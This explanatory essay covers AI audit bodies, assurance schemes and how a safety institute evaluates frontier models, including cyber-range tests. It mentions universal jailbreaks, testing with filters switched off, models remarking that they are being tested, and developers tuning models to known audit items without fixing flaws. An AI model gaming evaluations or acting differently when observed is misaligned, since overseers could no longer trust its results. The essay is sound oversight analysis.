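# Audit bodies and independent assurance schemes for AI systems

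## What is an AI audit, and who can carry one out?

An AI audit examines an AI system, or the company behind it, against stated claims or criteria and reaches a reasoned conclusion that other people can rely on. Auditors have long examined company accounts and workplace safety in this way, but auditing AI is recent. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) dates the research field from a 2014 article by Sandvig and co-authors. Early AI audits mostly dealt with systems that had one job, such as screening applicants or reading medical images. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has no single job, and many of its uses appear only after release. This makes it much harder to decide what an auditor should check and against which claims or criteria.

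An audit body is a public or publicly authorised organisation that audits AI, sets the rules for auditors, or does both. Some of the terms used to describe this work sound similar but have different meanings.

### The terms

Suppose that a company sells a chatbot and publishes this claim: "Our model refuses requests for help with weapons."

An evaluation is a test or analysis of what a model can do, tends to do, or can be made to do. For example, testers might write 1,000 requests for help with weapons, some blunt and others disguised as fiction or split into harmless-looking steps, and find that the model refuses 970. That count is a measurement that nobody has yet used to judge anything, and it depends heavily on the requests. A test can also fail to measure what it is meant to. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers,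 gives the example of questions about pathogens, which may measure general knowledge of microbiology rather than the ability to make a biological weapon.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "verification" to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true. Taken literally, the company's claim is false, because thirty requests for help with weapons got through. The company may answer that it meant "almost always", or that it never counted hunting rifles as weapons. So the verifier first has to establish which weapons the claim covers, which version of the model it applies to, which filters are switched on, and how many failures it allows in how many attempts. The thirty failures matter more than their share of the requests suggests, because a person who wants the help needs only one wording that works.

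An auditor draws on both kinds of work, but also asks who wrote the 1,000 requests, whether the company's engineers knew them in advance, whether customers get the version that the testers got, and what the company did about earlier failures. The auditor weighs the answers and writes an opinion with reasons. Mökander and colleagues distinguish compliance audits, which compare a system with a fixed rule, from risk audits, which are open-ended. A compliance auditor would check the refusal rate against a set figure, while a risk auditor would try to work out how a determined person might get round the refusals.

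Certification is narrower. An assessor states that a product, process or organisation meets a given standard. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses the word only for statements by a third party and calls the maker's own statement a supplier's declaration. The invented company has made a declaration at best. Before anyone could certify the chatbot, someone would have to write a standard. If that standard required the model to refuse 99 of every 100 requests from a defined set, the model would fail, because it refused only 970 out of 1,000. An auditor can report on the model without such a standard, which is one reason Mökander and colleagues warn against equating an audit with a certificate.

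Accreditation is formal recognition that an auditor or certifier is competent and independent. It does not cover the AI model itself, and an accredited laboratory can still get the wrong result when it tests a model for weapons-related risks.

Assurance is the general term for all the ways of giving outsiders justified confidence in a system. Brundage and colleagues point out that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. If a company retrains its chatbot the day after a test, the earlier result describes a version that nobody uses any more. Certifiers of ordinary goods deal with the same problem by repeating some of their checks at intervals, which Carnahan and Phelps call surveillance.

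### Who audits

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international standard for this vocabulary, sorts assessors by their connection to what they assess. A first party provides it, a second party has a user's interest in it, and a third party has neither connection. An outside consultant who carries out a company's internal audit on its behalf and under its control is still doing first-party work.

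Internal audit is a function within a company that checks the company's governance and risk controls and reports directly to the board. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, trace the discipline to the 1930s and describe it as standard in listed companies and financial firms. A company can staff the function itself, outsource it, or keep a chief audit executive and bring in specialists. The great advantage of internal auditors is their access. At the invented company, they could read the messages in which engineers discussed the thirty failures, which few outsiders would ever see. But Mökander and colleagues see a higher risk of collusion, and note that executives may ignore findings that threaten the business.

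Internal audit matters here partly because few other checks cover the way developers run themselves. At the end of 2025, Gomez and colleagues saw little evidence that assurance at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, went beyond technical tests and security certificates. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI moves toward broader assurance by requiring developers who sign it to assign responsibility for assessing how they manage systemic risk, and to report the results to the board or its equivalent.

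A company can also hire an outside auditor, as it does for its accounts. It chooses and pays the firm, and the contract sets the scope. In AI these contracts are mostly bespoke and rarely public, according to Brundage and colleagues, and the developer can greatly influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. An auditor hired this way may meet the international definition of a third party but still have an interest in keeping the company as a customer.

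A publicly appointed auditor is usually a private organisation, but a public authority decides who may carry out audits or who does so in a given case. Carnahan and Phelps describe a long-running American example outside AI, in which the Occupational Safety and Health Administration recognises private laboratories that assess products for use at work and continues to audit the laboratories. Public appointment limits whom a company can hire, but does not by itself determine who pays.

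Finally, a public body can audit AI systems with its own staff. The usual comparison is with the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves medicines. Mökander and colleagues expect such an agency to make audits uniform and independent, but also to lengthen waits and perhaps reduce innovation. They doubt that every country would accept the verdict of another country's agency. AI safety institutes are public bodies that test advanced models and develop testing methods, but they usually lack the power to block a release.

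The labels do not fit public bodies neatly. ISO/IEC classes consumer-protection regulators as second parties, whereas Brundage and colleagues count testing by British and American government institutes as third-party work. Writers on AI mostly follow Brundage's looser usage. The difference matters when a government is also a customer for the model it tests.

### What an auditor examines

Mökander and colleagues proposed dividing AI auditing into governance, model and application levels. They argued that audits have to cover all three because some risks can be dealt with at only one of them.

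A governance audit examines the company that develops the model. The auditor reviews the company's procedures, identifies who is responsible for what, and checks that records exist from design choices through to test results. For the weapons claim, the auditor finds out whether anyone at the company can stop a release when the refusal rate drops, and whether anyone has ever done so.

A model audit covers the model itself, after training and before release. Mökander and colleagues suggest starting with four properties: performance, robustness against unexpected or hostile inputs, resistance to the extraction of training data, and truthfulness. The 1,000 requests are part of this kind of audit.

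An application audit examines a product that someone, often another company, has built on the model. The auditor checks whether the product's purpose is lawful and fits the uses that the model's developer allows, then tracks the product's effects on people over time. For example, a firm that builds a chemistry tutor on the invented model might give the model instructions that make it more forthcoming, and the figure of 970 would no longer hold.

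Mökander and colleagues argue that models need auditing as well as the applications built on them, even though people are harmed through the applications. The developer controls things that application builders cannot repair, such as the training data, and can take precautions against foreseeable misuse. They also say that model audits cannot do everything. What counts as unjust discrimination varies with the setting and the country, so an auditor can learn only so much about it from a model that has not yet been put to any use. Findings at one level can also help auditors at another. An application auditor can use the model's known limits to decide where to look, and a governance auditor can check whether the developer learns from failures found in applications.

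Later writers define the scope of an audit differently. Gomez and colleagues keep the governance and model levels but add a "system" level, which covers access controls, monitoring, incident response and the protection of the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Even a model that refuses every harmful request needs these protections, because its refusals don't stop someone from stealing its weights. They also judge that findings about a model go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest, which gives a board a practical reason to want both. Brundage and colleagues want frontier auditors to assess the developer as a whole, because a model can do harm inside the company even if it is never released.

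How much an auditor can learn at any level depends on their access. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) describes kinds of access using terms from software testing. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to the system and study the outputs. With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some internal information, such as the probabilities from which the model picks its next word. With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the whole model, including its weights, and can train it further to see what changes. The paper adds "outside-the-box" access, which covers documents, training data and the company's own test results. A governance audit could hardly begin without much of this material.

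### From standard to consequence

Even a careful audit can have no effect. A working audit scheme needs a standard to audit against, an auditor, someone who checks the auditor, a reader who can use the report, and consequences that depend on the findings.

The standard has to cover whatever could cause the harm. Carnahan and Phelps point out that a safety standard for a coffee pot is no use to a buyer worried about electric shock if it covers the cord but not the heating element. A standard for whether an AI model refuses to help with weapons would have the same defect if it covered only requests in English. Carnahan and Phelps also prefer standards that specify how a product must perform but not how it is designed. Here, that would mean setting a refusal rate rather than requiring a particular filter. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in August 2025 that technical standards for evaluating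 the capabilities of frontier models were lacking, which made results hard to compare.

An accreditation body normally checks that the auditor is competent and independent. Carnahan and Phelps explain that accreditation bodies declare their own compliance with the relevant standard and also assess one another. For frontier AI, Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation.

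Mökander and colleagues recommend sending the full report of a governance audit to the company's own directors, and note that such reports usually stay private. For application audits, they recommend publishing at least a summary. Who reads a report matters because a regulator, an insurer or a large customer can act on a bad one in ways that an ordinary user cannot.

The consequence may be a fine, a recall, a lost contract or a postponed release. American rules for children's products combine independent testing with civil and criminal penalties and a recall system. By contrast, according to Carnahan and Phelps, a supplier's own declaration is generally enough where failure would do little harm, or where penalties and withdrawing the product from the market can deal with it. The weapons claim seems poorly suited to such a declaration, because nobody can recall an explanation once a chatbot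 has given it.

Brundage and colleagues argue against relying on companies to publish their evidence for everyone to judge, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. The invented case illustrates both problems. The thirty requests that got through are the best evidence against the company's claim, but publishing them would show every reader thirty ways past the refusals. The figure of 970 means little to someone who cannot tell whether the requests were hard. Companies also choose what to publish, and can soften or withhold a bad result. Some of these writers work for organisations that carry out or promote outside assessments, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the point about confidentiality holds regardless.

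The opposing worry is that an audit may reassure people without informing them, since the public has to take the auditor's word. Mökander and colleagues warn that, without clear institutions, outsiders can hardly verify a company's claim that its system has been audited, and that such claims may make harms worse. Casper and colleagues describe one way an audit could give false reassurance. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. The invented company could train its chatbot on the 1,000 requests, score 1,000 out of 1,000 and still be vulnerable to a new wording. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers can interpret an audit only if they know what access the auditor had and which methods it used. Brundage and colleagues have proposed a scale for this purpose, called the AI Assurance Levels, that grades how much confidence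 a frontier audit can give.

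## Should a public body audit AI itself or supervise private auditors?

A government that wants AI companies audited can employ the auditors itself, supervise private firms that do the audits, or divide the work between the two. In each case it has to decide what its central body may do, who works there, who pays for it and who can interfere with it.

### What a central body needs

A public body's mandate largely determines whom it hires. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), a comparison of audit regimes in high-risk industries, reproduces figures showing that monitoring staff make up 98% of the combined number of monitors and lawyers at the US Food and Drug Administration, but only 3% at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer law largely through legal cases. A government that gave AI audits to an agency staffed like the Federal Trade Commission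 would have to build an inspectorate almost from nothing.

Inspectors also need the legal power to obtain information about what they inspect. According to Stein and colleagues, American regulators of aircraft, medical devices and nuclear cybersecurity can demand information at any time, whereas those responsible for company accounts or the security of the power grid can do so only when they suspect a problem. For AI, the researchers recommend that governments guarantee access by law and connect audit results to enforcement. Without those powers, a body could report an alarming finding and the company could still release the model.

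The source of a public audit body's budget affects its independence. A minister can cut a government grant after an unwelcome finding, while a levy paid by a few very large companies gives each of them some leverage. Stein and colleagues recommend a mix of public money and industry fees. They also warn that public auditors may be less independent than they look, because politicians can pressure them and inspectors may hope for jobs at the companies they inspect.

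### Nine audit regimes compared

Stein and colleagues studied nine oversight regimes. Eight were American and covered aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, credit ratings, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, defence contractors and power grids. The ninth was the European Union's regime for large online platforms.

An audit can be divided into three stages. The first is developing the audit by writing the rules and choosing the methods, the second is collecting the evidence, and the third is judging the evidence and writing the report. To test an AI model on a benchmark, for example, an auditor chooses or writes a set of questions, runs the model through them, and uses the scores to decide whether the model needs more tests or changes. Different organisations can carry out different stages. In aviation, public bodies are heavily involved in all three. For radio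 devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government judges only the auditors.

The team then rated seven factors in each industry as high, medium or low. Four of them make up what the paper calls criticality: how uncertain the risks are, how badly outsiders could be hurt, how hard it is to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the evidence is. The other three are market concentration, the scarcity of the skills auditors need, and public interest in the risks. Most of these are hard to measure directly, so the team estimated uncertainty from the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in draft, harm from a British government register of national risks, scarcity of skills from salaries, and public interest from the number of Google News results.

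The table gives the average scores from Stein and colleagues, from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and their estimates of audit staff at the public body. The last column shows how many staff an AI audit body would have if it matched each industry's ratio of staff to revenue, assuming an American AI industry worth $25 billion. A dash means their staffing comparison has no figure.

| Regime | Average score | Stages the public body takes part in | Audit staff | Staff scaled to AI |
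|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear cybersecurity | 2.66 | All three | 40 | 1,250–2,000 |
| Aircraft | 2.43 | All three | 1,800 | 600–900 |
| Medical software and devices | 2.29 | All three | 1,200 | 100–200 |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | All three | – | – |
| Defence contractors' cybersecurity | 1.86 | Two | – | – |
| Power grid cybersecurity | 1.86 | Developing only | Under 30 | 250–400 |
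| Credit ratings | 1.50 | Developing only | 30 | Under 30 |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Developing only | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Radio devices | 1.43 | Developing only | Under 30 | Under 30 |
| Advanced AI | 1.70–2.86 | Undecided | – | – |

Public bodies tend to do more of the auditing where criticality is high and a few firms dominate the market. This pattern describes what governments do, which may not be what they should do. Stein and colleagues say they did not measure whether any of the nine regimes works, or show that these factors cause the division of labour between public and private auditors. They assume that an audit system works well when the auditor's strengths fit the conditions of the industry, and they acknowledge that politics and history also shaped these regimes. Aviation ranks second in their list for public involvement, yet Brundage and colleagues treat the Boeing 737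 MAX disasters as a warning about excessive self-certification.

Some of the substitutes are also rather poor matches. The harm score for medical software comes from the British register's entry for an accident involving dangerous goods. The appendix rates the evidence for radio devices as highly sensitive, but the main text gives its lower sensitivity as one reason for the light public role. The average for AI ranges from 1.70, below the score for power grids, to 2.86, above the score for nuclear cybersecurity. A government therefore can't use the comparison to determine which industry AI resembles. AI ranks near nuclear power if one expects catastrophic risks from it, and much lower otherwise.

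### Three steps and two tasks

From these cases Stein and colleagues derive a three-step procedure for assigning a piece of audit work.

1. **Criticality.** If the risks are severe or poorly understood, the claims are expensive to verify, or the evidence is sensitive, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should do the work. A company should choose its own auditor only where the risks are well understood and the test is standardised.
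2. **Efficiency.** The government asks who has the staff, skills and access for the work, or could build them most cheaply. A large volume of audits that need no sensitive information favours private firms.
3. **Suitable auditor.** The government picks the type of auditor whose strengths match the answers. Public bodies offer independence and legal access but expand slowly. Private firms that companies choose for themselves expand faster but have a reason to be lenient.

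Suppose the government wants to know whether the model built by the invented chatbot company from the previous section could help someone make a biological weapon. The testers need white-box access, partly so that they can retrain the model to remove its refusals. The work is critical because the possible harm is severe, the methods are not standardised, and a detailed result could guide an attacker. Stein and colleagues collected staffing estimates from 11 specialists at AI companies, regulators, universities and non-profits. The resulting range for deep-access tests that try to draw out dangerous abilities was 10 to 100 full-time staff for a month, assuming that AI proves highly critical within one to three years. A public body could still handle the number of tests, because only a few companies build such models. The suitable auditor is therefore a public body or outside experts it appoints,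 who may need security clearances. Stein and colleagues suggest that officials and appointed experts could work in one team with senior staff from the company.

The same government may also want a review of the company's governance documents, including its risk register, emergency procedures and rules for approving a release. The company could still cause just as much harm, but auditors in other industries already review such documents, publishing most of them would not help an attacker, and the reviewers need no access to the model. The estimated staffing is one to three people for two to eight weeks on quality management, one or two people for one to four weeks on risk management, and one more person for a week or two to judge the evidence, a total of 4 to 34 person-weeks. Stein and colleagues would leave such reviews to private firms, with a public body accrediting them and penalising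 poor work.

This division of labour makes sense for each task separately, but the government needs both results to be right to judge the danger. Suppose the public testers find that the model can help with a weapon, while the private reviewer wrongly reports that a safety committee has the power to stop the release. The government would then underestimate the danger, even though its own test was sound. It can guard against this only if it also sees the private reviewer's evidence. Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies have access to information held by auditors as well as by the companies.

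### How many people would it take?

Stein and colleagues conclude that if AI remains highly critical and a few companies dominate it, a public body in a jurisdiction like the United States will need hundreds of audit staff. Gathering evidence on a single threat could occupy up to a dozen people. Most staff would probably need technical skills, since technical specialists make up more than 70% of the Food and Drug Administration's audit teams.

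The scaled numbers behind this conclusion are weak, and the paper itself describes them as rough first approximations. The nuclear figure is the highest in the table because the calculation divides a small number of inspectors by the tiny market for cybersecurity products at nuclear plants, rather than by the plants' revenue. The figure for company accounts counts two officials at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, who deal with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), but leaves out the PCAOB's own inspectors.

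The specialists estimate that four of the kinds of model test they list would each take 10 to 100 people for a month: expert attacks on the model, deep-access tests, studies of how people use it, and assessments of its wider effects on society. All four would take 40 to 400 months of one person's work for each model. If six companies each released two major models a year, a public body doing all four would need roughly 40 to 400 full-time staff. This separate check suggests that "hundreds" is plausible, but so is a much smaller body that tests only for the worst dangers.

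Hiring even a few dozen such people may be slow, because AI companies compete for the same specialists. Stein and colleagues reply that public bodies have built the skills they needed in the past, and suggest that a body keep a pool of accredited outside experts under contracts agreed in advance. The body could then bring in more people for a busy month without employing them permanently.

### The case for private auditors

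Brundage and colleagues doubt that governments can keep up with frontier AI, because it changes quickly, auditing it takes deep specialist knowledge, and most governments struggle to recruit and keep people who have it. They also argue that making governments the main auditors would concentrate too much power in one place, since governments will already regulate AI, enforce the law and use AI for national security. They want private organisations to carry out most audits while public authorities set minimum requirements for auditors and punish negligent ones.

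Brundage and colleagues disagree with Stein and colleagues mainly about dangerous-capability tests that require deep access to the model. Both groups want private firms to do much of the work under public oversight, and Brundage and colleagues include government entities among the possible auditors. They also report that tests by the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release, which is some evidence that public testers can do useful work.

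On those tests, Stein and colleagues have the better case, because secrecy matters more for them than for any others and the number of models is small. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors, but they point out that an auditor usually has far less money than the AI company, so fear of a ruinous lawsuit may lead it to decline work on the riskiest systems. They propose limited legal protection for auditors who follow good practice. A public body could instead make the tests part of its staff's duties.

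Private auditors need supervision because a company can shop around for a favourable opinion and an auditor can do less thorough work than it should. Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that would grant and revoke accreditation, inspect the work of audit firms and fine them. It would also set standards, subject to final approval by government. It could pay more than government salaries, which matters because the industry it oversees is so lucrative. One way it might inspect an audit is to have a second auditor repeat it with the same access, then compare the conclusions.

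They also suggest ways to prevent capture, in which an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. A significant number of board members would come from outside the AI and audit industries. To limit the influence of any one government, the body would draw on several sources of funding, and several governments could appoint and remove board members. That last idea looks difficult because governments that compete over AI would have to agree on who may inspect audits containing some of their companies' most valuable secrets.

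### How the PCAOB supervises auditors

Brundage and colleagues take the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) as their main model. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. It is a non-profit corporation, but the Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its board and approves its budget. Public companies still hire and pay private firms to audit their accounts, and the PCAOB supervises those firms.

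The PCAOB has power over accounting firms because they must register with it before they may audit companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States. A firm that lost its registration could no longer do those audits. The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they audit more than 100 public companies, and smaller firms once every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. Its inspectors review a selection of each firm's audits, most chosen by risk and some at random.

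The first part of an inspection report covers failures in particular audits. The PCAOB initially keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls private, which gives the firm a reason to fix the problems before the criticisms become public. If the firm has not satisfied the board within 12 months, the board publishes them, as the PCAOB (2026) did in two cases on 1 September. The board can also punish breaches of its rules by fining firms, suspending or revoking their registration, and barring individuals. In January 2026 it announced sanctions against an audit firm, one of the firm's owners and a former audit manager.

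Outsiders watch most closely the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means that the auditor signed an opinion without enough appropriate evidence to support it. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports a combined rate of 8% for the four largest firms in the 2025 inspections, down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. Deloitte and EY each had 5%, PwC 9% and KPMG 13%. The rates were much higher at the next two firms, BDO (34%) and Grant Thornton (33%). For audits of brokerage firms, Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) gives a rate of 66%, down from more than 75% the year before.

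The falling rates would support the model if they showed that inspection improves audits, but they may have another cause. *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), published on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds that chance explains the drop at 1 in 14,000. It considers a change in how firms audit, in how the PCAOB inspects or in the PCAOB's attitude as a regulator, and finds it odd that the PCAOB has said so little about the cause. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* describes a board and inspection programme that are both mostly new, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether audits have improved or inspections have become gentler.

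The deficiency rate also does not estimate how many audits are deficient overall, because inspectors mostly pick risky ones. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, adds in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. A body overseeing AI auditors would face the same problem. It could count badly documented audits fairly easily, but it would also need to know how often auditors had missed a dangerous model.

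The PCAOB is a non-profit funded by a levy on industry, but politicians still have power over it, and its freedom to pay well has depended on their consent. Canadian Accountant reports that the board survived a serious attempt to abolish it, then had its budget cut by 9% and its staff by about 5%. The cuts roughly halved the salaries of the chair and other board members. The fee that companies and brokers pay to support the board fell by 18.4%, to $306 million. An AI overseer built the same way would be open to the same political pressure from the start.

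### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark propose a larger role for private organisations. Governments would set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator and follow its rules. The government would supervise the regulators and could withdraw a licence. California's SB 813, under which the state designates private verification organisations, has a similar structure.

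This gives private bodies more authority than the PCAOB model does, because the private regulator decides how companies should reach the public goal. Supporters hope that competition will reward regulators who find cheaper and better methods, which a government agency might take years to adopt. For example, if one regulator discovers that automated monitoring catches misuse better than an annual inspection, it can offer companies the monitoring at once.

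The companies are also the private regulators' customers, and the easiest way to attract them may be to ask less of them. Government supervision can counter this only if officials can tell a lenient regulator from an efficient one. For common harms, such as fraud carried out with a chatbot, they could compare the number of incidents under each regulator. For rare catastrophes, they would have almost nothing to compare. Suppose companies under a lenient regulator have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and companies under a strict one have a 0.2% chance. The lenient regulator would still have about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a catastrophe, against 98% for the strict one, so a decade without one would hardly distinguish them.

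The government would therefore have to inspect the private regulators' methods, which requires much of the expertise it was supposed to avoid hiring by using a regulatory market. Regulatory markets look more promising for frequent, measurable harms than for weapons risks.

### A standing board for audit standards

Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, propose a permanent board that would keep revising how auditors examine AI. They argue that fixed standards go out of date too quickly. In less than a year, ChatGPT moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then gained the ability to accept and generate images. A standard written for the original chatbot would not have covered much of what the later product could do. Dangers can also change while a model stays the same. A model that poses no biological risk today may pose one if someone later connects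 it to better biological design tools.

The board would bring together companies, auditors, regulators and people affected by AI. Manheim and colleagues want it to rely mostly on principles, such as openness about how a company trained its model, and to supplement them with more specific rules that it can revise. They worry that a fixed numerical limit on risk would lead companies to get as close to it as they can. Auditors would also have to report serious failures that the company repaired during the audit. Otherwise the public would never learn that the company had built an unsafe system and needed an outsider to notice the problem.

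Manheim and colleagues describe the board's power in two ways that are hard to reconcile. They argue that auditors should establish facts and leave regulators and lawmakers to set requirements, just as a financial auditor can report that a company is insolvent but cannot close it. Elsewhere they want standard-setters to define tests that a model must pass, with development or release halted if it fails. A board with that power would effectively be a regulator and would need a legal mandate.

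The proposal leaves a coalition of companies, auditors and governments to decide how the board is funded and structured, and whether it should accredit auditors as well as publish standards. It also acknowledges that a board would not by itself solve the problem of capture. AI companies could gain too much influence over a board because they know the most about their own systems and can afford to send people to every meeting. A board could help any of the other designs keep its methods up to date, but someone else would still need to inspect the auditors and punish bad work.

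### Cost and delay

Any of these designs could make AI development slower and more expensive. Brundage and colleagues accept that higher levels of assurance cost more and that automation will not remove all of the cost. They worry in particular that if auditing stays voluntary, careful companies will pay for audits while careless competitors save the money. A general requirement would remove that disadvantage, but if the standards were poor, it could burden companies without making anyone safer. As a compromise, they suggest that governments begin by requiring audits of the AI they buy for sensitive uses such as health and defence.

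Specialists' estimates collected by Stein and colleagues suggest that most model tests would take about a month and a governance review up to two months. Doing both at the same time might delay a major release by one or two months, provided the auditors were ready to start. If a company made three major changes a year, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT, and had to wait for a full audit each time, it would spend three to six months of the year waiting. Auditors would presumably not repeat the governance review after every change, but a new model could still need new tests for weapons risk.

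When a public body appoints the auditor, Stein and colleagues expect the extra bureaucracy to cause delays, which contracts agreed in advance could reduce. Testers could also start before the model is finished, which would leave less to do just before release, although they would still have to check the final version. Manheim and colleagues recommend examining some models during training, mainly because dangerous abilities may appear suddenly.

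Different national rules could add further costs, because companies would have to repeat similar audits for each government. Manheim and colleagues point to medicines, where inconsistent national standards have led to needless duplication and hurt poorer countries most. Governments could accept one another's audits of company procedures fairly easily. They will find it harder to share detailed results from weapons tests, which are the most expensive part of the work, so some duplication is likely to remain there.

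## How does an institute evaluate a model, and what can the result prove?

To evaluate a model, an institute agrees on access with the developer, chooses a danger to look for and turns it into tasks that the model can pass or fail. It then has to work out what the score means. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published the results of cyber tests on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American company Anthropic. One test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which no model had finished before. Mythos Preview finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

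### Access and the choice of risk

What testers can learn depends first on what the developer gives them. METR (2026), a research non-profit, lists what OpenAI gave it for a June test of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR could query the finished model and a "railfree" version. It could also read the raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. OpenAI supplied a guide to running the model as an agent, one that uses software tools over many steps, and answered a questionnaire about risk.

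Evaluators cannot answer some questions without seeing a model's reasoning. *Propensity Inference* (2026), a study of how a model's surroundings affect its behaviour, sought to count how often models remarked that they were in a test. This was possible for only some models, because in many cases the researchers had no access to the reasoning or saw only summaries.

An institute also can't test every model for every danger. In its first year, AISI concentrated on systems likely to match or surpass the best available. AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* includes effects on society and autonomous action online among its early risk areas, and the institute has tracked cyber abilities since 2023. Cyberattacks suit testing because a computer can check whether the attacker reached the data. Biological weapons are much harder to test for because nobody can let a model help build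 one, so testers measure parts of the work instead. For example, AISI has found that models outperform experts with doctorates at troubleshooting laboratory problems, which is worrying but falls far short of showing that a model can help someone build a weapon.

### From a threat to a task

A threat model describes who might do harm, how, and with what resources. AISI's simulated attack assumes an attacker who already has a way into a small company's network and directs an AI agent to carry out the rest of the attack.

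Security specialists call a simulated network like this a cyber range, and AISI named this one "The Last Ones". The agent has to explore the network, steal passwords, move from machine to machine and finally copy sensitive data out of a protected database. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) divides the 32 steps into nine milestones so testers can give credit for partial progress. AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours for the whole attack.

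AISI also uses shorter puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model exploits a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. But each puzzle tests a skill in isolation, while a real attacker has to complete dozens of steps in sequence, and an early mistake can spoil the rest.

Nobody defends the range's simulated network, and the agent faces no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access, but says it cannot be sure about well-defended ones. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* calls for tests with active defenders, because models may soon solve nearly all the tests without them.

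A failure can also be misleading. Mythos Preview did not finish AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office systems that came first, so the test provided almost no evidence of how well it could attack operational technology.

### Drawing out the model's full ability

Evaluators try to draw out everything a model can do, which they call elicitation. When a model fails, it may lack the skill, or the testers may have given it poor instructions, the wrong tools or too little time. In the range's original tests, the testers gave the agent a collection of hacking tools and a standard program for alternating between reasoning and action. For long attempts, they also condensed the record of earlier work so that the agent could keep going.

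AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, per attempt. Mythos Preview's results were still improving at that limit, and AISI expects a higher limit to improve them further. The figure of 3 in 10 therefore applies to the model with those tools and that token limit, and an attacker with more money might do better.

In another set of cyber tasks, AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth as many, so that it can compare old and new models under the same limit. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do. Even so, Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt. AISI estimates that each of these would take an expert at least eight hours. Once a model gets nearly everything right, a test can no longer measure how much better it is than its predecessor.

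### Safeguards and people

AISI can test a model with some of the developer's filters switched off, which measures what the model could do for someone who had got past them. A safeguard test measures how hard it is to get past them. In February 2026 AISI published an automated technique for finding universal jailbreaks, which are ways past a model's refusals that work for many different requests. The technique worked even against the best-defended systems.

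A model's capabilities and its safeguards can suggest different levels of risk. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) is a joint British and American test of a model from Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the model was well behind the leading American ones at offensive cyber tasks, but its safeguards did not block those tasks. A criminal might get more help from a weaker model that never refuses than from a stronger one with good filters. Moonshot also planned to publish Kimi K3's weights, after which it could not add filters to other people's copies.

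Neither kind of test shows what people can achieve with a model. Researchers need human participants to measure that. They can give one group the model and another only ordinary tools, then compare how well each group does. AISI has used human studies for some questions. It ran large experiments on how AI persuades people, published in *Science* in December 2025, and a pilot study of how much AI speeds up common office tasks.

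In the range test, humans provided only the estimate of 20 hours, so a government cannot use the result to determine how much more damage a novice could do with Mythos Preview than without it. Human completion times are also uncertain. In AISI's set of shorter cyber tasks, experts were timed on just over a third of the tasks, and the other times were estimates.

### What ten attempts can show

Ten attempts are too few to pin down a success rate. Statisticians express the uncertainty as a 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95 of every 100 repeated experiments. The Wilson interval works reasonably well for small numbers. For x successes in n attempts, with p = x/n and z = 1.96, its two ends are:

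(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 3 successes in 10, this gives a range of about 11% to 60%. Even at 11%, an attacker who tried ten times would have about a 69% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts were independent.

Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model at the time, averaged 16 without ever finishing. Most of that lead came from the three attempts in which Mythos Preview completed the attack. Its other seven attempts must have averaged about 18 steps.

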